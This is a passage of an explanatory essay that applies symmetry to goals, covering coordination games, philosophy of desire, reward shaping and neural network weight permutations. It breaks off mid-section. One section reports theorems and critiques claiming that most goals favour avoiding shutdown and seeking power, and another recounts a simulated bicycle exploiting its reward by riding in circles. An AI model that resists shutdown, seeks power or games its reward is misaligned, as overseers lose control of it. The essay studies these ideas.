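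In physics, too, some philosophers let the properties that a symmetry must preserve vary from case to case. In *Symmetries and Representation*, Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024) doubt that symmetries always preserve even what we can observe. They suggest a weaker rule, that a theory's symmetries must preserve the properties salient to that theory, such as the distance between two particles. For a goal, the salient properties are the ones that v depends on, such as the temperature of the room and whether the house is standing.

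In *What Are Symmetries?*, Baker (2022) goes further and treats a symmetry as a stipulation. On this account, the claim that two descriptions represent the same possibility is part of the theory from the start, not something derived from its laws. Goals often work in a similar way. A request for any number whose square is 2 makes √2 and −√2 equally acceptable, even though they are different numbers. Two end states can likewise satisfy the same goal without being the same state.

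## When do surroundings or other agents make equivalent end states unequal?

Reflecting a ball from the left well into the right one changes its relation to everything else, unless we reflect everything else too. That change may matter to something outside the wells.

### Galileo's ship

Galileo described the cabin below decks on a large ship. If the ship moves steadily, every experiment in the cabin turns out as it would in harbour, so passengers cannot tell whether they are moving unless they open a window.

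Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, build a general account on this example. They divide the world into a subsystem, such as the cabin, and an environment, such as the shore. If s is the state of the subsystem and e is the state of the environment, s ∗ e is the state of the whole. Some pairs do not fit together, because fields on the two sides of a boundary have to match where they meet. A symmetry σ of the subsystem is interior if, for every s and e that fit together, σ(s) and e also fit together and

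σ(s) ∗ e represents the same possible world as s ∗ e.

Speeding up a ship alone produces a different world, because it changes the ship's motion relative to the shore. Speeding up the ship and the shore together would make no difference. An example of an interior symmetry is a gauge transformation that changes the description of a region but not the description near its boundary.

The cabin can move without any change to the shore, so only the relation between them differs. With other symmetries, the surroundings have to change as well. Michael Faraday charged a large metal cage and went inside with candles and electrometers, but he could not detect the charge because it had raised the electric potential by the same amount everywhere in the cage. The raised potential would not have matched the old potential outside, so the change required putting charge on the cage's exterior.

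Greaves and Wallace argue that local symmetries, whose changes can vary from point to point, can produce effects like that of Galileo's ship, and they count Faraday's cage as an example. Many philosophers had thought that only global symmetries, which make the same change everywhere, could produce such effects. Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, argues that Greaves and Wallace compare the wrong things. They check whether the mathematical descriptions of the two parts match at the boundary, but one physical state can have several descriptions. Gomes fixes a convention for describing each state and then checks whether the physical states match. By this test, Galileo's ship still shows an effect of a symmetry, but local gauge symmetries produce no such effects. Gauge transformations can produce them only if they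 make the same change throughout a region, and then only in some circumstances.

Both accounts agree about the ship and treat its isolation as approximate. Greaves and Wallace remark that a satellite receiver in the cabin would have spoiled Galileo's experiment.

### Surroundings that share the symmetry

The condition for an interior symmetry is too strict for most goals, because two different worlds can meet a goal equally well. Let v(s ∗ e) measure how well the whole situation meets a goal. Two matching end states are equally good in surroundings e if

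v(σ(s) ∗ e) = v(s ∗ e).

The earlier condition, v(gx) = v(x), involves only the end state. When the surroundings are included, the code that uses the answer determines whether √2 and −√2 are equally good.

We can also work out which surroundings are harmless. Suppose that transforming the subsystem and its surroundings together never changes v, and that σ leaves these particular surroundings as they are, so that σ(e) = e. Then

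v(σ(s) ∗ e) = v(σ(s) ∗ σ(e)) = v(s ∗ e).

If a goal doesn't itself favor one of the equivalent end states, surroundings can make them unequal only by lacking the symmetry that relates them. Suppose a ball can settle in either of two identical wells. A lamp hung midway between them lights both equally. If the lamp hangs above the left well instead, someone who wants the ball in good light will prefer that well, but someone who only wants the ball to come to rest still has no reason to prefer either.

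End states that are equivalent for an isolated system may stop being equivalent once something outside the system can distinguish them, and they do if the goal depends on that difference.

### Hearts on the right

The human body looks roughly symmetric from outside, but its organs are arranged asymmetrically. The heart points to the left, the stomach and spleen are on the left, and most of the liver is on the right. Roughly one person in 10,000 has the whole arrangement reversed, which is called situs inversus totalis. Most of these people are healthy, and some learn of the reversal only from a scan for something else. Each organ keeps its place relative to the others, so the blood vessels connect as usual.

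When a person's organs are mirror-reversed, appendicitis usually hurts on the left, which can mislead a doctor, and a surgeon transplanting an ordinary heart has to reroute the veins. The person's molecules are not reversed, so they have the same left-handed amino acids as anyone else and can digest the same food. If every molecule were mirrored too, the person could not live on ordinary food, because mirror-image enzymes do not fit most ordinary nutrients.

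Mixed layouts, in which some organs are reversed and others are not, are much more dangerous and often involve severe heart defects. If we treat the heart as the subsystem and the rest of the body as its surroundings, reversing the heart alone changes how its chambers line up with the veins and lungs.

In early mouse embryos, a flow of fluid favours one of two mirror-image organ layouts. In 1976, William Layton reported that about half of the mice with two copies of a mutation called *iv* had reversed organs. He suggested that the normal gene determines the layout and that without it the layout is random. Biologists later found that the gene makes part of the motor that drives cilia, tiny hairs that sweep fluid to the left across the embryo. In 2002, Shigenori Nonaka and colleagues pumped fluid across mouse embryos in the lab. A strong enough flow to the right reversed the layout in normal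 embryos, and an artificial flow could also determine the layout in mutants whose own cilia did not move.

Chance does not always produce a consistent layout. Serena Tan and colleagues (2007) examined mouse embryos with a mutation in another cilia motor gene, *Dnahc5*:

| Layout of the organs | Share of mutant embryos |
|---|---|
| Normal | 25% |
| Completely reversed | 35% |
| Mixed | 40% |

If the sides of three organs were set independently, only two of the eight combinations, or 25 per cent, would be consistent. With five organs, about 6 per cent would be. In fact, 60 per cent of these embryos had consistent arrangements, so the organs' sides were still largely set together. Some of the mixed embryos had hearts or lungs with two left-type or two right-type sides. Such an organ is closer to symmetrical, like the ball balanced on the hilltop, but it works worse than either lopsided version.

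These results suggest that development has a narrow target early on and a wider one later. Normal embryos almost always end up with the heart on the left, so the whole process, including the flow, targets one layout. But once an artificial flow has reversed the side, the embryo does not correct the change and builds a reversed body. For the later stages, the two consistent layouts are therefore equivalent, and a mixed layout is a failure to reach either. Someone who wants a healthy mouse would group the end states the same way.

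### Two strangers and ten levers

Another agent can also make equivalent end states unequal. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive the amount written on it; otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9.

Someone playing alone could pull any of the nine and would have no reason to touch the tenth. But the strangers have no shared labels for the nine levers. If each picks one of them at random, they match one time in nine and receive an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. If both pull the distinct lever, they receive 0.9. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each pulls the distinct lever with probability p and otherwise picks among the nine, the average is

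0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is highest at p = 1. The distinct lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12.

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes the game in terms of groups. We can reorder the nine levers in 362,880 ways without changing the game, as long as the 0.9 lever stays in place. The nine levers therefore form one orbit, and the 0.9 lever forms another by itself. Reordering the levers the same way for both players changes nothing, but reordering them for only one player can turn a match into a miss.

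Taking the quotient obscures this problem because it treats the nine levers as one end state. Two players who pull different levers have then both reached that state, although neither receives a reward. Whether they achieve their shared goal depends on which lever in the orbit each of them pulls.

### How Other-Play uses symmetry

Programs often learn cooperative games through self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. In the lever game, one training run may settle on the fourth lever and another on the seventh. Two agents from the same run earn 1, but an agent from the first run earns nothing when paired with an agent from the second. Researchers call pairing agents from different runs cross-play.

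Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average payment when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ of the game.

The training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game. "Always pull the fourth lever" then averages 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, while "pull the 0.9 lever" still earns 0.9. Agents trained with Other-Play learned to pull the 0.9 lever and coordinated with agents from other runs.

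Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they exchange limited hints. The five card colours can be swapped without changing the rules, which gives 120 symmetries. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.32, and adding an extra training task as well raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club who played with both kinds of agent averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

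### Ties that no symmetry explains

Some Other-Play agents still used private codes. For one agent, a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours leaves this code unchanged, so training with swapped colours cannot remove it.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that several incompatible policies can all maximise the Other-Play objective. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. The two plans are equally good, but the players fail if one repeats and the other switches. Relabelling the levers leaves each plan unchanged, so no symmetry of the levers maps one plan to the other, and they lie in different orbits.

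A third lever removes this tie. After a match, only repeating stands out, because the other two levers are interchangeable. After a mismatch, only the lever that nobody pulled stands out. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Expected Return Symmetries* that players who receive a point per match then average 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 points over the two rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a shared tie-breaking rule makes Other-Play optimal for the problem as they formalise it. They take this as a reason to change the problem, because strangers have not agreed on an arbitrary rule in advance.

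### Finding symmetries or doing without them

Hu and colleagues had to give their program the symmetries, whereas Muglich and colleagues let agents learn a larger group from experience. This group contains transformations that turn the best policies into equally good ones, even if they change the course of the game. For example, if matching on one action gives a reward immediately and matching on another gives the same reward a step later, swapping the actions changes the sequence of events but not the total reward. In Hanabi, Other-Play with the 120 colour symmetries averaged 8.61 in cross-play when combined with their training method, and Other-Play with eleven learned symmetries averaged 21.64.

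In a cooperative cooking game, the same method raised the cross-play average from 6.74 to 15.8. But the average with training partners fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two narrowed mostly because training partners did worse together. The method also fails in the two-round game with two levers.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) present a method that does not require finding symmetries. They give agents a bonus for acting randomly during training, then make each agent always take its most probable action. With a small bonus, learning can end in any of several matching conventions. They prove that with a bonus above some threshold, learning always ends in the same policy, which has every symmetry of the game, just as a lightly loaded stick has only one stable position. The proof covers idealised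 learning in infinitely small, exact steps. They withdrew an earlier claim about noisy steps of ordinary size after finding a mistake, but still expect it to hold.

In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus increased the cross-play average from 15.45 to 24.45. But too much randomness can also destroy good plans. In one test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can show Bob the animal at a loss of 8, and a correct guess earns 10, for a net gain of 2. Leaving the game earns 1. When the bonus is large enough to remove arbitrary signals, Bob no longer guesses reliably even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to leave.

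Most of these studies train every agent with the same code and vary only the random starting point. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes Other-Play look better than it is. In the card game Yokai, agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same implementation. This supports the usual same-code test, though only for one game and one training method.

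Sometimes no option stands out. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) ask two agents to pick the same card from five interchangeable ones. Other-Play prevents habits such as always picking green, but it leaves the agents with no basis for choosing the same card. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see, for seven steps before choosing, which card its partner is attending to. The partner's attention breaks the symmetry between the cards, and both agents can see this. The method had the highest cross-play scores in all three games they tested.

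*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends Other-Play to agents with separate payoffs. This prevents simulated conformists from all settling on the same first guess before they have seen any evidence.

### When the levers have names

Language models receive descriptions in words, which can distinguish otherwise interchangeable options. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models another version of the cat and dog game. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can show Bob the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or signal by switching a light on or off, with no deduction. Showing the animal guarantees 5, whereas the light helps only if both players interpret it the same way.

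Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat. In one game, GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean dog, and each model called its own reading the usual or natural one. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it went from showing Bob the animal about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. It now always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models do not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

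Names can help if everyone uses them the same way, but players may rely on other differences instead. In another game, players could agree on a lever that paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Players programmed by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while players programmed by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment. Either rule would have worked if both players had followed it.

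Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of written principles telling an agent to avoid any signal that it could replace with an equivalent one. These principles nearly state Other-Play in words. The models then consistently showed Bob the animal, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the principles also made the models too cautious. The models kept taking the safe option in games where the players could have built up a convention during play.

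## Should a goal be identified only up to symmetry?

The proposal to identify goals "only up to symmetry" combines two claims:

1. Interchangeable end states: any member of an orbit can satisfy the same goal.
2. Interchangeable goals: two goals are the same goal if a symmetry turns one into the other.

Suppose three robots each move a ball in a double well. The first rolls its ball to the bottom of the nearer well, so it treats the two end states as interchangeable. The second always uses the left well, and the third always uses the right. Reflection turns the goal "left" into the goal "right", so if goals are identified only up to symmetry, the second and third robots have the same goal. But if they shared one ball, each would keep moving it out of the well where the other had put it.

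Reflection leaves the goal "either well" unchanged, so the claim about interchangeable goals matters only for goals that favour some members of an orbit over others.

### Any sloop or a particular one

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar ambiguity in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). "I want a sloop", a type of sailing boat, can mean either of two things:

- There is a sloop x such that I wish to have x.
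- I wish that there were a sloop x such that I have x.

Quine calls the desire for one particular sloop relational, and the desire for mere "relief from slooplessness" notional. In his similar example, Witold may want a particular candidate to be president, or may only want the country to have a president.

A goal with interchangeable end states is notional. The robot that accepts either well aims to make "the ball is at the bottom of a well" true, without aiming for a particular well. It doesn't aim for both wells either, just as a person who wants a sloop does not want every sloop. It fully succeeds when the ball is at the bottom of one well, even though the other is empty.

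The two kinds of wish can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose only one sloop, the *Petrel*, is for sale. One buyer wants a sloop and another wants the *Petrel*. Both save money, haggle with the seller and sign a contract if they get the chance. But if the *Petrel* sinks before delivery and the seller offers an identical sister ship, only the buyer who wanted any sloop accepts. If both boats had been for sale from the start, a small discount on the sister ship could also have revealed the difference between the buyers.

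The end states that satisfy a notional wish need not form a single orbit, just as the solutions to the eight queens puzzle do not. Either a large sloop or a small one would satisfy a wish for "a sloop", for example, and no symmetry maps one to the other.

Quine then found a problem with relational wishes. A buyer may want the boat in a photograph and refuse the boat on the slipway without realising they are the same boat. Quine's solution, applied to this case, treats the wish as a relation between the buyer, the boat and the attribute of belonging to the buyer. This relation holds however we describe the boat.

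Symmetry-related end states are distinct but may be hard to tell apart. A robot can aim specifically for the left well only if something distinguishes left from right, such as an instruction in its memory or a lamp above one well. A relational goal for one member of an orbit therefore requires an asymmetry in the agent or its surroundings.

### Swapping the apple and the cherry

Interchangeable goals look more plausible when the agents never meet. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider the video game character Pac-Man at a junction. Going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right leads to an apple or a cherry. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and Pac-Man chooses the outcome with the highest one. The orbit of a utility function contains every way of assigning the same numbers to the outcomes:

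| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Pac-Man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

If every permutation of the outcomes preserved the goal, all six rows would describe one goal, so a Pac-Man that wanted to die would have the same goal as one that wanted an apple.

We could allow only permutations that also preserve the maze's layout. Swapping the apple and the cherry passes this test, since both lie to the right, but swapping either with the ghost does not. But "get the apple" and "get the cherry" are still different goals. A Pac-Man with the first goal would trade a cherry for an apple, and one with the second would make the opposite trade.

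The two goals share a first step, because Pac-Man has to turn right and stay alive to reach either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli use orbits to show that many goals share such steps. If a utility function favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with the apple's produces one that favours the apple, and swapping it with the cherry's produces one that favours the cherry. These swaps turn the two functions in the table that favour the ghost into four different functions that favour a fruit, so at least twice as many functions favour survival as favour the ghost.

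Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem concerns any decision-maker with adjustable settings, such as a utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that n permutations turn each setting that favours A into settings that favour B, and that no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. They call such a decision-maker retargetable, a term Flint used in much the same way for the robot whose instruction we can change from "left" to "right".

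A decision-maker can be retargetable without maximising utility. One that picks an outcome at random will pick a fruit two-thirds of the time, whatever its utility function. But a decision-maker that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, and a weak one may not be either. The learning program DQN could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult adventure game, so permuting the rewards could not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. They speculate that most reward settings will eventually produce agents that seek power, in the sense of keeping many outcomes within reach.

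### Which permuted goals are possible?

Turner, Tadepalli and three colleagues published an earlier version of this argument in 2021. It assumed that if an agent could have one utility function, it could have any permutation of it. Turner later called this assumption unrealistic. Designers usually reward a few observable features, such as points scored, and most permutations of such a reward would give unrelated numbers to similar situations. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore counts only permuted settings that are possible.

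This restriction can remove the result completely. In one of Turner's examples, the reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's final coordinates. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and earns −(a + b), while going right ends at (1, 1) and earns a + b. Swapping the weights a and b changes neither total, so an agent that goes left still goes left after the swap, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect most agents to go right.

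The count also depends on whether we treat equivalent end states as one. If the designers can reward "fruit" but cannot distinguish apples from cherries, there are only two outcomes, the ghost and fruit, and two ways to assign them the numbers 10 and 5. One assignment favours each outcome, so the two-to-one majority for survival disappears.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this dependence in a thought experiment. The 2021 argument implies that most permutations of a utility function favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most permutations favour going there.

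If we accept this conclusion, designers could make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. But then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the same problem applies to the original argument for avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best choice. But this person did not avoid crime by luck, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values to acts at random.

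The objection does not refute the theorem, which counts settings without giving their probabilities. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know how likely its training was to produce each permuted goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI. If all members of an orbit are about equally likely, it is useful to know that most of them favour survival, but they are still different goals.

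### Two runners and one prize

Goals that refer to the agent itself provide the best case for treating goals as interchangeable. Suppose Ana and Ben run a race and each wants to win. Swapping the runners turns Ana's goal into Ben's. We would naturally say that they want the same thing, but only one of them can get what they want.

The philosopher John Perry (1979) describes a related puzzle about belief in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realised that he was that shopper. He changed his behaviour when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" does not explain the change unless Perry also believes "I am John Perry". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* points out, every other customer could believe that John Perry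 was making a mess without rearranging their own cart.

If another shopper had thought "I am making a mess" at that moment, the thought would have been false, although Perry's was true. Perry therefore distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Two people who think "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state but believe different things.

The same distinction applies to wanting. Ana and Ben are in the same state, which each would express as "I want to win", but Ana wants Ana to win and Ben wants Ben to win. Ana's coach wants the same result as Ana but is in a different state, which leads the coach to shout advice instead of running.

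The philosopher David Lewis gave a different account that makes it easier to say that the runners share a goal. García-Carpintero, in *Token-Reflexive Presuppositions and the De Se*, credits Lewis with the name "*de se*" for thoughts about oneself as oneself. For Lewis, the object of such an attitude is a property that people attribute to themselves. Ana and Ben then both want the same thing, to have the property of winning.

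Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected the puzzle in 2013, arguing that the topic is "an illusion", while *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's reply to them "devastating". We can see that Ana and Ben want different results without settling that dispute.

It is still reasonable to say that the runners have the same goal, because a single explanation covers why both train, eat carefully and sprint at the end. Similarly, two copies of a chess program playing each other have identical code, including the instruction to win. Someone who wanted to predict or modify their behaviour would reasonably say that they have one goal.

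But this way of counting leaves out which end state satisfies whom. Ana's target set contains the outcomes in which Ana wins, and Ben's contains those in which Ben wins, so the sets do not overlap. The goals differ even without conflict. If Ana and Ben each want to be healthy, both can succeed, but Ana's recovery from an illness does not satisfy Ben's wish.

### Rewriting one preference

Some transformations change how we describe a goal without changing the goal. Suppose Pac-Man values the apple at 10, the cherry at 5 and the ghost at 0. It can have the cherry for certain or take a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the apple and a 60 per cent chance of the ghost. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so Pac-Man takes the cherry.

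Doubling the three utilities and adding 3 gives 23, 13 and 3. The cherry is now worth 13 and the gamble 0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 3 = 11, so the choice is the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant never changes a choice between gambles.

Squaring the original utilities gives 100, 25 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. But the gamble is now worth 40 and the cherry only 25, so Pac-Man takes the gamble. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) the well-known result that positive scaling and shifting are the only changes to a utility function that preserve every such preference.

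We can use this fact to test the claim about interchangeable goals. Let v(x) be the utility of end state x, and let g be a symmetry that returns every end state to its original place after n applications. If g turns the goal into a rewritten version of the same goal, then there are numbers c > 0 and d such that

v(gx) = c v(x) + d

for every x. Applying g a total of n times multiplies v by cⁿ and adds a constant, but it must also return v to its original values. Unless v is the same everywhere, this requires cⁿ = 1, so c = 1. The constant added after n applications is then nd, so d = 0. Therefore

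v(gx) = v(x).

This also holds if v is the same everywhere. So a symmetry from a finite group can turn a goal into the same goal only if the end states the symmetry exchanges are already equally good under that goal.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning allows more ways to rewrite a goal, because a program collects rewards at many steps and tries to maximise the total. It usually multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied how to add rewards that guide learning without changing which plans are best. Their method chooses a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and changes the reward R for moving from s to s′ to

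R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose a learner can reach an exit through a left or a right room, and γ is 0.5. Let the potential be 2 at the start, 6 in the left room, and 0 in the right room and at the exit:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to left room | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 |
| Left room to exit | 8 | 8 + 0 − 6 = 2 |
| Start to right room | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
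| Right room to exit | 2 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 |
| Total for left route | 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Total for right route | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

With the original rewards, the first step to the right gives the larger reward, although the left route is better overall. With shaping, the first step to the left gives the larger reward, which can help a learner find the better route. Shaping lowers the total reward of both routes by 2, the potential at the start, because the potentials of the rooms cancel out. The left route is therefore still better by 1.

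Many reinforcement learning programs start with estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a program with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the original rewards but adds the potential to its starting estimates. For a broad class of programs, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

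Added rewards that are not based on a potential can change the goal. Klassen's presentation *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Its designers had rewarded it for moving towards its destination but not penalised it for moving away, so it could collect the reward again on every lap. With a potential-based reward, moving away subtracts what moving closer added, apart from the effect of discounting.

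### Equivalent in one environment

Two reward functions can also be equivalent in one environment but not in another. *STARC* (2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For instance, an action that ends in the toss of a fair coin might give a reward of 4 for either result, or 8 for heads and 0 for tails. Both versions average 4, and no policy can control the coin.

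Requiring two utility functions to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to agree on the best one. If we raise the apple's utility from 10 to 100, Pac-Man still likes the apple best. But the gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the apple is now worth 40, so Pac-Man now prefers it to a guaranteed cherry. Skalse and colleagues point out that people often use learning programs that aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking.

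*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) standardises reward functions so that those that rank policies the same way become identical. This is like forming a quotient, except that it merges descriptions of a goal instead of end states. We can then measure the distance between two goals. On the scale in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs have a distance close to 0.5.

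Suppose a corrupt official can fix the race between Ana and Ben. Since one of the runners must win, raising Ana's chance lowers Ben's by the same amount. A reward for Ana's victory and a reward for Ben's victory therefore rank the official's policies in opposite orders, so the two rewards are at distance 1. Swapping the runners turns one goal into the other, yet the two goals are further apart than almost any pair of unrelated goals.

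Even reward functions at distance 0 can favor different actions when the environment changes. If the coin lands heads three times in four instead of half the time, the reward function that gives 8 for heads averages 6, while the one that gives 4 for either result still averages 4. A learner that could get a guaranteed 5 elsewhere would toss the coin under the first reward function but not the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, then for any average reward, some reward function equivalent in the old environment gives the action that average.

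## Are networks with reordered hidden units one solution or many?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its error on a set of examples is small. The final weights are an end state in a state space with one axis for each weight. The network's function is the output it gives for every possible input, and many weight settings produce the same function. Whether training has one target or many depends partly on whether we count weight settings or functions.

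### Why the order makes no difference

Consider a network that passes a number x to two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The network multiplies each result by that unit's output weight and adds the two products. With suitable weights, it computes

f(x) = 3·relu(x) + 5·relu(−x).

The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 3, and the second has −1 and 5, so the network computes 3·relu(x) + 5·relu(−x). Swapping the units reorders the two terms but doesn't change their sum. Each output weight has to move with its unit, because swapping only the input weights would give 3·relu(−x) + 5·relu(x), which is a different function.

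Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give a short general proof. Let the matrix W₁ hold the input weights, with one row per unit, and let W₂ hold the output weights, with one column per unit. If every unit applies the same function σ, the network computes W₂σ(W₁x). A permutation matrix P reorders the units, and its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Reordering before or after applying σ gives the same result, so

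W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

In a deeper network, we can reorder each hidden layer separately if we rearrange the next layer's input weights to match.

A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three such layers and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. If exactly two units in a layer have identical weights, swapping them changes nothing, so the counting rule for attractors gives half as many copies.

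### The average of two copies

If we list each unit's input weight and then its output weight, the two versions of the small network are (1, 3, −1, 5) and (−1, 5, 1, 3). Their average is (0, 4, 0, 4), where both input weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. The correct outputs for the inputs 1 and −1 are 3 and 5, so the mean squared error is (9 + 25)/2 = 17.

The error rises steadily along the straight line from either copy to this midpoint, reaching about 4.6 a quarter of the way along. Researchers call the largest extra error on the line between two networks the loss barrier, and here it is 17. Two descriptions of one function can therefore lie far apart, with much worse networks between them.

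The midpoint resembles the hilltop of the double well, because swapping the units leaves it unchanged. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, note that two units with the same weights receive the same updates, so they stay the same throughout training. Together they can do only what one unit could. In the small network, such a pair can at best get f(−1) right and output 0 for the input 1, which gives a mean squared error of 4.5. Programmers avoid this problem by starting from random weights.

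### Equal odds for every ordering

Random starting weights make the units different, and training then ends at one particular ordering. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, set out two conditions under which every ordering is equally likely:

1. The random start treats all the units in a layer alike, so any starting weights are as likely as a reordered version of them.
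2. Training is equivariant under reordering.

Let A(θ) be the weights that training reaches from the start θ, and let π be a reordering of the hidden units. The second condition is equivariance, A(πθ) = πA(θ). If θ leads to one copy of a solution, πθ leads to the reordered copy, and by the first condition the two starts are equally likely. Standard methods such as gradient descent and Adam are equivariant because they update every unit by the same rule. A method that set each unit's step size by its position in the list would not be equivariant.

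Suppose we train the small network with small steps to output 3 for the input 1 and 5 for the input −1. Each input weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, and the output weights start positive. A unit with a positive input weight responds only to the input 1, and one with a negative input weight responds only to −1. In a quarter of runs, the first unit's input weight starts positive and the second's starts negative, so the first unit learns the output 3 and the second learns 5. In another quarter, the roles are reversed. In the remaining half, both input weights start with the same sign, and the network never learns one of the two outputs.

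Training is equally likely to reach any of the reordered copies, but each run ends in only one, just as each ball on the Mexican hat settles at one point. A ball released from the centre starts in a symmetric state, whereas a network's random weights break the symmetry before training begins. Ainsworth and colleagues accordingly describe the choice of copy as "determined only by random seed", the number that sets a program's random choices.

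Some training methods add randomness, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If the list of units to switch off is fixed, training is not equivariant, because the list refers to particular units. But if the program draws the list at random and treats all units alike, every ordering is still equally likely.

### Scaling a unit's weights

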